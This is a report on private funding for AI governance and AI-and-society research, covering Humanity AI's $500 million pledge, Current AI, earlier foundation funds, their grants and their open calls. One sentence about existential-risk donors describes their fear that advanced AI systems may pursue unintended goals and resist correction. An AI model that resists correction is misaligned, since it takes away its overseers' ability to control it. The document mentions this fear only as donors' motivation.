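# Humanity AI, Current AI and public-interest funding for research on AI governance

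## Who pays for research on AI and society

Research on AI and society examines how artificial intelligence affects people and institutions, and who controls it. It draws on law, sociology, economics, political science and computer science. Universities and public research councils pay for some of it, and private donors pay for much of the rest. Two large new sources of private money appeared in 2025. Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations, began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February with $400 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. In October, ten US foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year initiative of $500 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Foundations in the US and Europe had run similar schemes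 since 2017, and their record is a fair guide to what a large pledge means for researchers seeking grants.

### What the researchers do, and why they need grants

AI governance researchers work on laws, technical standards, company policies and treaties for AI, and on the bodies that enforce them. A typical example is the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, which drafts policy frameworks meant to protect people's safety and civil rights. The Ford Foundation's grant record, *Institute for Advanced Study*, lists $200,000 of core support for the two years from October 2023.

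Sociotechnical research studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and rules around it. A technical study of hiring software might measure how accurately it ranks applicants. A sociotechnical study would also look at how recruiters use the ranking, what they do when they disagree with it, and whether rejected applicants can complain to anyone. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, won a grant for this kind of work in 2017. The Omidyar Network (2017) said the project's researchers would use ethnographic methods (close observation of people at work) to study "intelligent" systems that depend on human labour and find out why that labour so often goes unnoticed. The researchers hoped their results would help regulators, so the distinction between the two kinds of researcher is loose.

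Neither kind has much to sell, because the people who would gain from an audit of a welfare algorithm can rarely buy one, and the companies that could afford it are often the ones under study. Grants therefore pay the salaries. Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch organisation that examines algorithms for fairness, used one to hire full-time staff, as it explains in the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. The European Disability Forum now employs a full-time AI policy officer with money from the same fund. Before that it relied on digital rights groups for guidance, its director writes in the European AI & Society Fund's *About Us*. Such posts are precarious because a grant may not be renewed. In the round that renewed Algorithm Audit's, 14 of the 24 existing grantees that applied got money.

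### Two groups of private funders

Existential-risk (or x-risk) funders are donors and grantmakers whose AI giving aims chiefly to prevent advanced AI from causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Most of this money comes from a few living people who made fortunes in technology. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These donors worry that AI systems more capable than people will pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction, or that someone will use such systems to build a biological weapon or seize power. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good, and they reason that even a modest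 chance of losing humanity's whole future justifies spending a great deal to reduce it. They fund governance research as well as technical work, usually where it bears on the most powerful models.

Public-interest AI philanthropy is giving that aims to make AI serve the public and be accountable to it, with attention to rights, work, democracy, education and culture. Most of its money sits in the endowments of general-purpose foundations. The Ford Foundation's endowment was $16 billion when it issued *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*. US tax law makes private foundations spend roughly 5% of their assets a year, so Ford must spend several hundred million dollars annually, and AI competes for that money with every other cause it supports. The harms these funders name mostly exist already. In the Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other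 Funders Launch New Initiative*, Laleh Ispahani, who ran the foundations' US programme, listed racially based risk scores that keep people in prison needlessly and deepfake videos that erode trust in democracy, with economic upheaval and job loss still to come. Some of the money also pays for building technology. Current AI, for example, funds "open" AI, a label that usually includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

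The two groups overlap. Both draw on technology fortunes, since eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up the Omidyar Network. In the network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), senior vice president Michele Jawando hoped to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms". The Ford grant to the Princeton working group likewise covers "near- and long-term harms". The groups differ in which harms they prioritize.

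### How foundation money reaches a researcher

The money starts as a commitment, a sum that a funder has promised but may not yet have paid or assigned to a recipient. Foundations that announce a commitment together can spend it in two ways. In aligned grantmaking, each foundation makes grants from its own budget, by its own procedure, towards shared priorities. In a pooled fund, the foundations put money into one account and grant it jointly. Humanity AI planned to use both. The Marietta Times (2025) reported that Humanity AI's partners began coordinating their own grants in autumn 2025 and would pool new money in 2026.

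A pooled fund is often an account and a committee with no legal existence of its own, so it needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project or person without charitable status. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors does this for Humanity AI, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Researchers use fiscal sponsors too, because many US foundations give only to organisations with 501(c)(3) status, the tax status of a US charity. University scholars can receive these grants through their university, but an independent researcher or a new group usually has to find a sponsor, which takes the grant, keeps a percentage as a fee and pays out the rest.

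Funders can choose recipients through invited grants or open calls. With an invited grant, the funder's staff ask an organisation they already know to submit a proposal. With an open call, also known as a request for proposals, the funder publicly invites applications from anyone who meets the criteria.

A headline pledge is therefore much bigger than the sum open to applicants. It may include grants that members made before the announcement. It usually covers several years, and $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year. Members also give part of the money through their ordinary programmes. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* counts the programme's own grants towards the foundation's commitments to both Humanity AI and Current AI. A researcher who waits for a joint call will miss that money. Pooled funds may still award their grants by invitation.

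### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, 2017–2022

One early fund's money can be traced because outside evaluators published its accounts. The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman and others launched the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund on 10 January 2017 with $27 million. Hoffman and the Omidyar Network promised $10 million each, Knight $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each, according to the Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The Miami Foundation served as fiscal sponsor. The MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center were the fund's "anchor institutions", with seats on the board that would distribute the awards.

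Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, put the money raised at $26 million. The missing million matches Pallotta's share, and he does not appear in their list of donors. About $23 million went out as grants to 39 organisations, by three routes:

| Route | Awards | Total | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | 5 | $14,482,436 | The two anchor institutions |
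| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | Organisations known to the fund's director or the anchors |
| Open call, 2019 | 7 | $750,000 | Applicants with a project on AI and the news |

The organisers opened under 3% of the launch figure to people they did not already know, and only for work on one subject. They had said in the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, "Currently, we are not planning an open call for funding." They wanted to move fast, and in 2017 the field was small enough for a well-connected director to know a good part of it. This approach concentrated the money. Academic institutions received 80% of it, and the two that helped to choose the recipients received about 62%. Only 15% of grantees were outside the US. Etulain and colleagues concluded that the fund "could have done more" on diversity, and suggested that later funders consider caps on grants to any one type of organisation.

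One in four of the fund's grantees could link its work to an explicit policy change, such as a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Seven grantees, which received $1.4 million in total, reported no results beyond their own outputs. The one-in-four figure is probably somewhat high, because the evaluators relied heavily on what grantees told them and were hired by the fund's fiscal sponsor.

### The $200 million pledge of November 2023

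The next big US announcement involved nearly eight times as much money but left much less of a record. On 1 November 2023, while in Britain for a speech on AI and a global summit on AI safety, Vice President Kamala Harris announced several initiatives, including one by ten foundations: Packard, Democracy Fund, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They had "collectively committed more than $200 million", according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). Their five aims were to protect democracy and rights, steer innovation towards the public interest, strengthen workers, make AI companies more transparent and accountable, and support international rules. They set up a network to coordinate their giving, which the Ford Foundation described as "aligning grantmaking".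 The announcement did not mention a joint account or an open call.

The $200 million was most likely largely a total of grants that the ten foundations had already made or promised, though members described it differently. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes them as "already investing" the money, and the Open Society Foundations wrote that the group "collectively have $200 million invested in this field". The day after the launch, Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported that the foundations had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much more would follow. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition* (2023) instead describes the ten as coming together "to invest $200 million", which sounds like money still to come.

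How the ten spent the money is mostly unknown. They do not appear to have published a joint report of their spending, and since each paid from its own budget, there were no joint accounts to publish. A few individual grants are public. Ford approved its $200,000 for the Princeton working group in the month of the announcement. In July 2024 the Kapor Foundation promised nearly $1.5 million for responsible AI, including a new university programme in technology policy and fellowships in federal agencies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (2024). Whether either sum counts towards the $200 million is unclear. A Ford spokesperson told Beasley that the foundation mostly gives its AI grantees multi-year general operating support, which is money for running costs that a grantee can spend as it sees fit. This is about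 the best kind of grant to have, but it goes to established organisations.

### The European AI & Society Fund

In Europe, seven funders had pooled their money three years earlier, launching the European AI Fund (2020) on 23 September 2020 with the Network of European Foundations as host. They were Mozilla, Luminate, Stiftung Mercator, the Open Society Foundations, and the Mott, Oak and King Baudouin foundations. The first call for proposals offered €1 million, which the funders later raised to €1.55 million and divided among 16 organisations, according to the King Baudouin Foundation. The fund, now called the European AI & Society Fund, says it has since awarded €13.6 million from 20 foundations to organisations in 27 countries. That is small compared with the sums announced in the United States, but it counts grants already awarded.

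Most of the European AI & Society Fund's recipients are campaigning and civil society groups, but it also pays for research. It gave €450,000 to eight fellows who study market power in the AI industry, about €56,000 each, according to its *Four programmes to shape AI*. In 2025 it received 325 proposals in an open call for grants to hold those who misuse AI to account, and funded 15 of them, less than 5%, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*.

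The European AI & Society Fund's 2026 call, set out in *Building Narrative Power*, offers €2 million in grants of up to €150,000. It opened on 16 July and closed to first-stage applications on 31 August. The money is for developing and testing ways of talking about data centres, jobs and young people's lives, on the theory that technology companies have so far told the story of AI largely unopposed. The call would suit research on how audiences respond to such messages, but not work on drafting liability rules. Applicants must be registered organisations in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, and up to three can apply together. They should generally not ask for more than their previous year's budget, which rules out large grants to very small groups. The fund normally pays half the grant on signing, 40% midway and 10% at the end.

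The fund expected to invite about 25 applicants to a second round and fund at most 15 projects. It told applicants that the field has "far too few open applications for funding". It will announce its decisions on 14 December 2026. Projects start in February 2027 and must finish by September 2028, and the fund has warned grantees not to rely on an extension.

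## Humanity AI: what was pledged and what has been granted

Humanity AI launched on 14 October 2025 with ten members: the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur and the Omidyar Network co-chair it, according to the Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). All but Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel had also joined the $200 million pledge of 2023. Mellon is a major funder of the humanities, Doris Duke supports performing artists and Lumina works on education after high school, which probably explains why culture and education are so prominent in the coalition's plans.

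The members chose five issue areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). The areas are broad enough to cover most research on AI and society. Under security, for instance, the MacArthur Foundation mentioned driverless cars and automated credit decisions, while the Omidyar Network mentioned AI risks in critical sectors such as energy.

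Members take some input from the group on their aligned grants, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. At the launch, the coalition did not say how much of the $500 million would go to aligned grants and how much would go through the pooled fund at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors.

Beth Goldberg, who became executive director on 29 July 2026, leads the pooled fund's small staff. She came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes free, open-source tools, where she had run research for eight years. She also teaches a graduate course on AI and democracy at Yale. The Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) credits her with helping to design an AI-assisted digital town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Humanity AI had announced its first pooled grants before she arrived. The funders had probably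 also settled the subjects of its first open call, since the announcement of her appointment listed them.

### Is the $500 million new money?

The foundations' launch releases promised "new investments", and the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* put the total at "more than $500 million in new investments" over five years. Most of the 2023 coalition used less firm language for its $200 million. The firmer wording suggests that Humanity AI's figure consists mainly of grants still to come.

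A new grant need not mean extra spending, though. A foundation that already planned to give $5 million a year to AI projects could report $25 million of new grants over five years without changing its plans. The launch releases didn't give each member's share of the pledge or what each was spending on AI before October 2025, and both figures are needed to tell whether the pledge raised spending. MacArthur counts grants from its ordinary technology programme towards its commitment, and other members may do the same. So the $500 million is most likely a forecast of future AI grants, including an unknown amount that the members would have given anyway.

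### Grants from the members' own budgets

MacArthur has given the clearest account of its aligned grants. In February 2026 it announced $10 million for eight organisations:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | Expanding its work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2 million | Helping decision-makers understand AI and write policy for it |
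| London School of Economics | $2 million | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1 million | International dialogues on AI and geopolitics |
| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | A network of journalists who report on AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | Research on measuring AI's effects on the economy and workers |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | Work on civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
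| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI infrastructure for civil society |

All of the money except the Pulitzer Center's $1 million went to universities, think tanks and research groups, although some of it pays for forums and dialogues. Most of these are well-known institutions, and MacArthur did not mention an application process. An individual researcher's best chance of getting any of this money is probably to work for a recipient or collaborate with one.

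Other members have also announced AI grants, but it is unclear whether they count these towards the $500 million. Mellon gave Emory University $1.8 million for research on ethical AI, including support for a network of AI researchers in Atlanta (Emory News, *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research*, 2026). Mellon also funded HathiTrust, a digital library of 19 million volumes, to develop AI services for finding and using its books (Cohen, 2026). Doris Duke and Mozilla committed $6.5 million to a programme that involves performing artists in developing technology (Doris Duke Foundation, *Announcing a Multi-foundation $6.5M Commitment*, 2026). In July, the Doris Duke Foundation (2026) announced five more grants with Ford, worth more than $4 million over five years, for technology in the performing arts.

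Mellon also runs its own competition for academics. Its 2026 call invited humanities research or teaching projects on two themes, one of which, "Unruly Intelligences", includes AI. Grants range from $250,000 to $500,000 over up to four years. Universities limit who can apply. The University of Minnesota's *Mellon Foundation Call for Concepts 2026* (2026) allowed three applications from each of two campuses, so scholars there first had to pass an internal selection.

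### The first pooled grants

On 12 May 2026 Humanity AI announced "more than $18 million in new pooled grants", in the words of the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. This was generous wording, because $10 million of it had no recipients yet. Humanity AI had set that money aside for an open call later in the year. The remaining $8 million or so did go to named organisations, ten of which got $500,000 each:

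| Main activity | Recipient | What the grant is for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI Now Institute | Policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government |
| Research | Council on Foreign Relations | Analysis and public discussion of AI policy, through its LEAD AI project |
| Research | Distributed AI Research Institute | Connecting researchers who work with communities |
| Research | Partnership on AI | Joint research by companies, academics, media and civil society |
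| Advocacy | Center for Democracy and Technology | Defending civil rights and liberties before legislators and regulators |
| Advocacy | Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | Accountability and repair for harms from AI and other digital technology |
| Advocacy | Student Defense | Guidance on AI for colleges, especially those short of money |
| Advocacy | TechEquity | Holding technology companies accountable for their economic effects |
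| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | Training and connecting journalists who report on AI |
| Culture | Kinfolk Tech | Using art and technology to change how people remember the past |

By this count, research and advocacy received $2 million each, and journalism and culture received $500,000 each. The sorting is approximate because AI Now campaigns as well as doing research, and Student Defense, a legal advocacy group, is getting money to produce guidance.

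The descriptions of the research grants are vague, but one recipient gave slightly more detail. Partnership on AI (2026) said it was working on how workers can steer AI towards higher incomes and less inequality, how AI systems could help people tell what is authentic, and how to assess new technologies such as AI agents early enough to take precautions. It did not tie its $500,000 grant to any one of these, so it may have some freedom in how to spend it.

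All the research recipients work close to policy or to affected communities, which seems deliberate. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* says, in a section headed "Building Power, Not Just Commentary", that the grants are not for "thought pieces about what AI should be". Siegel wants evidence to help the public interest side win arguments. That could suit a governance researcher whose work feeds into regulation well, but probably not someone developing a theory of algorithmic authority.

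The members published different lists of recipients. Ford named all ten $500,000 grantees but referred to 12 organisations. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) named nine of the ten, leaving out the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. The Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) named seven. Mellon and Omidyar both introduced their lists with "include", so these were selections. The other two of Ford's 12 are almost certainly the partners in AI Civics, a public education programme. Ford said AI Civics would receive $3 million. Data & Society (2026), which leads the programme, said it would receive $2 million, and the Digital Public Library of America announced $1.1 million, according to the National Diet Library's *米国デジタル公共図書館(DPLA)、Humanity AIから110万ドルの助成金を受領* (2026). With the ten $500,000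 grants, that makes 12 organisations and $8.1 million, which also explains the "more than" in "more than $18 million".

Humanity AI does not appear to have invited applications for this round, so the funders most likely picked organisations they already knew. Three of the recipients, AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society, had received MacArthur's aligned grants three months earlier. AI Now's two grants total $2.5 million.

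### AI Civics

The largest award in the first round went to a programme that teaches people how to influence decisions about AI. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) contrasts this with "AI literacy", which mostly means training people to use AI tools. A literacy course might show a warehouse worker how to write a good prompt, while a civics course would explain how the worker's union could bargain over the software that sets shifts, or how residents can contest a data centre's building permit. The institute argues that literacy programmes make job loss look like the fault of workers who failed to retrain. Its researcher Anuli Akanegbu reached a similar conclusion in a study of Atlanta, finding that government and industry promoted AI skills without saying clearly which ones workers needed.

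The idea came partly from public events that Data & Society held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025. Attendees said they used AI but worried about its hidden downsides, and wanted a way to act on those concerns. They had chosen to attend events about AI, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider public wants, though they are better evidence that libraries are a sensible place to start.

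Meg Young runs the programme. She studies AI governance and has a background in participatory action research, in which the people being studied help to design and carry out the research. The programme begins in libraries, through the Digital Public Library of America, and Data & Society will then look for partners among labour organisations, faith groups and schools. It plans to write a curriculum with each main partner and publish it free online. Other organisations can ask to collaborate through a form, but Data & Society has not advertised grants for them.

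Data & Society announced AI Civics in February, three months before Humanity AI announced its funding, and was then looking for partners through 2029. Humanity AI is paying for a two-year programme, so the institute will probably need more funding from about mid-2028.

### The $10 million open call

Humanity AI opened its first call for proposals, "Communities Leading on AI", on 10 September 2026. Applicants could attend a webinar on 14 September and had until 21 October to apply through Lever for Change, a MacArthur Foundation affiliate that runs grant competitions.

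Applicants first had to fit one of three issue areas: education; labor and economy; or humanities, arts and culture. The call left out democracy and security, the other two of Humanity AI's five areas. This limited governance researchers, many of whom work on elections, policing, surveillance or the safety of AI models, though they could still propose work on the rules for AI in schools or workplaces. The announcement of the call still listed security among the initiative's aims (Humanity AI, 2026).

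The next test was who would run the project. The call was for "community-led" work, in which the people most affected by a technology set the goals and direct what happens. The project also had to take one of three approaches, which Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) illustrates with examples:

- **Shaping the rules.** Educators might hold a deliberative assembly to write AI guidelines for schools, or workers might organise for enforceable standards on AI at work.
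- **Building AI on community terms.** This covers datasets, audits and evaluations as well as infrastructure. Humanity AI would consider finished products if they were novel, filled a gap and had users as co-designers.
- **Challenging AI that serves people badly.** A coalition of workers might oppose AI surveillance on the job, or artists might use their work to contest the way people talk about AI.

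Humanity AI ruled out projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools or promote particular ones. It also ruled out projects "primarily about research without advancing community leadership and action". For example, a sociologist's proposal to interview nurses about hospital scheduling software and publish the findings would almost certainly fail. The same interviews might qualify if a nurses' organisation chose the questions and planned to use the answers in negotiating with the hospital. The sociologist would then be a partner in the nurses' project, with less control over what to study and perhaps less time to write it up.

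Applicants had to be based in the US and propose work with US communities, and the lead organisation needed 501(c)(3) status. Individuals could apply through a fiscal sponsor or another 501(c)(3) organisation, but this option appeared only in the full terms. The press release invited only "nonprofit organizations". In the labor category, Humanity AI said it particularly wanted work led by workers, but US unions usually have 501(c)(5) status and would have needed a charity to act as lead applicant.

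Grants run for up to three years and come in three sizes:

| Grant | Suggested uses |
|---|---|
| $75,000–$150,000 | An individual's focused project, a two-partner collaboration or a small pilot |
| $150,000–$500,000 | An individual's longer project, or a new organisation with a full-time team |
| $500,000–$1 million | A coalition, a large pilot or a multi-year technical project |

Humanity AI did not reserve money for grants of any particular size. The money could fund 10 grants of $1 million, 20 of $500,000 (the standard amount in the first round), or about 133 of $75,000. Where possible, Humanity AI will pay at the start of the grant, which helps small groups that have no reserves.

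Projects did not have to use AI. Where a model was central to the work, reviewers would give priority to open-weight or open-source models over closed ones. This suits work on community infrastructure, because the community can keep running an open-weight model whatever its developer does later. It fits less well with audits of the commercial systems that schools and employers buy, many of which run on closed models. The rule did not ban closed models, so researchers could still apply to do such audits.

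By early December 2026 Humanity AI does not appear to have named any winners or said how many people applied.

### Pace, openness and priorities

The $18 million of pooled money is 3.6% of the $500 million pledge, and the $8 million with named recipients is 1.6%. These percentages are a poor measure of how much the coalition has spent, because members can meet the whole pledge through their own grants. Adding MacArthur's $10 million brings the total to $28 million. Adding the grants from Mellon to Emory and from Doris Duke with Mozilla and Ford, on the generous assumption that they all count, brings it to about $40 million, or 8% of the pledge.

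At a steady pace, the coalition would have granted $100 million by October 2026. It may have done so, since foundations often make grants without announcing them. For example, Fast Company Middle East reported at the launch that the group planned to fund the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Berkeley Labor Center. Neither was among MacArthur's eight grantees or the first pooled recipients, but another member may have funded them. Outsiders cannot check the total without a list of which grants count toward it. The 2023 coalition did not provide such a list either. Humanity AI could easily fix this by asking members to label their aligned grants, as MacArthur has.

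The pooled fund has been slow, taking seven months to announce its first grants and nearly eleven to open a call. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community organisations in the second round of its People-First AI Fund, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). In *Countering the AI Arms Race*, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, argues that philanthropy at its best values "prudence over speed", and that a foundation could spend everything it has in a year and still fall short of what AI demands. He was writing about foundations in general, not answering a complaint about Humanity AI. His argument is reasonable for building institutions that need to last, but weaker for research on tools that schools and employers are buying now, because they may sign the contracts before the study starts.

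The record on openness is better. More than half of the pooled money announced so far is going through an open call, compared with less than 3% of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. However, the call is 2% of the whole pledge, and it excludes projects that consist only of research. MacArthur's aligned grants were much more favorable to research institutions, but MacArthur advertised no way to apply for them.

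Palfrey concedes that the coalition is small compared with the industry, and told Fast Company that even MacArthur's entire $9 billion in assets would not come close to what technology companies and their investors are spending. Humanity AI's five-year pledge of $500 million is a quarter of what one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised in seed funding. Palfrey says ten foundations can achieve more by sharing what they know, and Michele Jawando of the Omidyar Network says the aim is to bring more people into decisions about AI. These goals are modest for the amount pledged, and probably realistic.

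The coalition's focus on the United States is harder to reconcile with Palfrey's views. In his essay he writes that foundations must make "a conscious effort to support work beyond our borders", and that US legal norms are not enough to guide AI governance worldwide. Humanity AI's open call accepted only US applicants working with US communities. Researchers elsewhere have to seek funding from the members' separate budgets. MacArthur, for example, paid for the forum at the London School of Economics from its own budget.

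## Current AI: a fund backed by governments, foundations and companies

Unlike Humanity AI's open call, Current AI funds work outside the US. Its first grants went to organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and Brazil. It also builds its own products.

Martin Tisné founded Current AI, and President Emmanuel Macron launched it at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. Tisné already worked for two of its main backers. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) reports that he ran AI Collaborative, part of the Omidyar Network, and was France's special envoy for public interest AI at the summit. These roles probably helped him bring such different funders together.

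### Where the $400 million comes from

The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) has the full list of backers:

| Type | Backers |
|---|---|
| Governments | France, Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| Philanthropic core partners | AI Collaborative, Ford Foundation, MacArthur Foundation, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
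| Company core partners | Google, Salesforce |
| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, Norrsken Foundation, Pleias, Sakana AI |

The official list includes nine governments. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* also gave the number as nine but named ten, including India, which is not on the list. France is the only government among the core partners. The launch release attributed some of the $400 million to "other leading governments", but it is unclear how many of the other eight promised money and how many offered only political support.

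France's share is €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converted the $400 million total to €387 million. At that rate, France's share is about $103 million, roughly a quarter of the total. The launch release did not break down the rest. Some of it may never pass through Current AI's account, since MacArthur, for one, counts some of its own grants toward the total.

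Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, and people have sometimes talked about this target as if the money were already there. Six days before the launch, the chair of the French parliament's foreign affairs committee referred to a foundation endowed with €2.5 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). In July 2026, seventeen months into the five years, The Next Web put total commitments at just over $400 million, or about 16% of the target. Nearly all of that came from the launch.

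Current AI's legal form is unclear. Kahn called it a foundation with an "initial endowment", Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* called it a "global foundation and incubator", and The Next Web calls it a nonprofit. The difference matters to grant applicants because it affects how much Current AI can spend each year. A $400 million endowment, spent at the usual 5% a year, would provide $20 million annually. If the backers instead meant Current AI to spend the whole sum in five years, it would have $80 million a year. The second reading is more likely, because The Next Web describes the money as commitments, but Current AI does not appear to have published accounts that would confirm it.

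Outsiders know little about who controls the money, either. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May 2025 and began looking for its first chief executive in July. It does not appear to have published rules on how much say each backer has over grants.

### Data, openness and accountability

Current AI divides its work into three areas: data, openness and accountability. The data work involves opening up existing datasets and creating new ones, especially local ones in media, healthcare and education. Openness covers standards and tools that anyone can use and adapt. Accountability covers transparency, auditing and public engagement, and most governance research would fit there.

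Tisné told Kahn that a lack of data holds back public goods in AI more than a lack of computing power does. Developers of large models rely heavily on material from the internet, but much of the data that could help researchers cure cancer, or citizens analyse government policy, isn't online. Governments hold many of these datasets but make them hard to get, and they could create others that companies could not. On this view, helping a health ministry share its records safely could make a useful model possible.

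How far this is true depends on the model. Tisné wants to support small models for particular tasks, which use less energy and which he thinks developers can more easily keep free of bias. A hospital that wants such a model to read scans may well find labelled scans harder to get than chips. The cost of computing is much harder to avoid for a general-purpose chatbot. At the French parliamentary hearing, Benoît Tabaka of Google France said that companies developing AI models have to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros, particularly for computing. Current AI avoided this expense for its own chatbot by using a model that Swiss public institutions, including the national supercomputing centre, had already built.

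If patients' records are shared, someone has to decide who may use them, for what purpose, and what happens when a patient objects. Tisné said governments would have to share data in "a secure and privacy-preserving way", and working out what that requires is partly a job for governance researchers.

The French government, the largest known contributor, seemed to care most about data and tools. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, told the parliamentary committee that the foundation would support databases and open-source tools for innovation, and did not mention auditing. In his statement, Macron welcomed the help Current AI would give to French and European AI ecosystems. Researchers who want to audit AI systems are therefore working in the area the French government has talked about least.

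### What Current AI has built

Ayah Bdeir became chief executive in January 2026, eleven months after the launch. She had run AI strategy at Mozilla and earlier founded littleBits, an educational hardware company. Her background may explain why Current AI showed a device before it announced any grants.

The device, Suno Sutra, fits in a pocket and runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI developed it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit, and made it open source so that others can build on it. The two organisations presented it at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Current AI's invitation, *Making AI for everyone*, promised a platform on which communities could make their own AI tools with "complete privacy and control". The privacy claim is plausible, because a device that works offline need not send anyone's speech to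 a company's servers. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* reports that the presenters demonstrated the device live. The demonstration shows that the device works, but not whether a farmer with a strong regional accent would find it useful, and Current AI does not appear to have published a field trial.

At the start of July 2026, Current AI released the Open Source AI Gap Map, an index of open-source AI projects. It is meant to help people decide where to build and invest, according to The Living Library's *Open Source AI Gap Map*, so it may also indicate what Current AI will fund next. Its makers rate projects on how open, capable and widely used they are. In a description reproduced by beSpacific, they wrote that they had "identified and evaluated" more than 24,000 projects, but the first version covers only 421 products in depth, under 2% of the total. The rest will have no score until someone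 researches them.

The 421 products comprise 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects, made by 228 organisations. In *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was more excited about the data behind the map than the map itself. Current AI published the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, along with the scripts that helped gather it. A researcher studying who controls open-source AI could start from these files without a grant.

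Later that month, in Geneva, Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. It is the first stage of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to make an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts, according to *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, published by EPFL, a Swiss technical university. Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, a model that EPFL helped to develop. Its developers have published its training data and methods as well as the model itself, so outsiders can check what went into it.

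Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models on data provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability. These criteria are sensible for a public institution, but EPFL does not list general ability at tasks such as reasoning and coding among them, and people comparing Alpha Chat with a free commercial chatbot will notice that ability first.

Alpha Chat's design is more interesting for sociotechnical researchers. The chatbot does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting. It shows users how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete all their data with one click, and can show which tools it is using during a conversation. It is still unclear whether these features change users' behaviour. A researcher could test the energy display, for example, by giving it to half of a group of users and seeing whether they ask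 fewer questions than the rest.

Current AI has also agreed to work with the Japanese company Sakana AI on open technology for Japanese and for communities in the global South that large AI models serve poorly.

### The first grants

In June 2026 Current AI made its first grants, totaling $3.2 million. The recipients were Masakhane (a network of researchers working on African languages), the Institute for Worldmaking, Portal sem Porteiras and the African Internet Rights Alliance. The Next Web mentions three kinds of project: datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their territory in the Amazon, and tools for auditing AI systems. The language datasets are almost certainly Masakhane's, and the audit tools are probably the African Internet Rights Alliance's.

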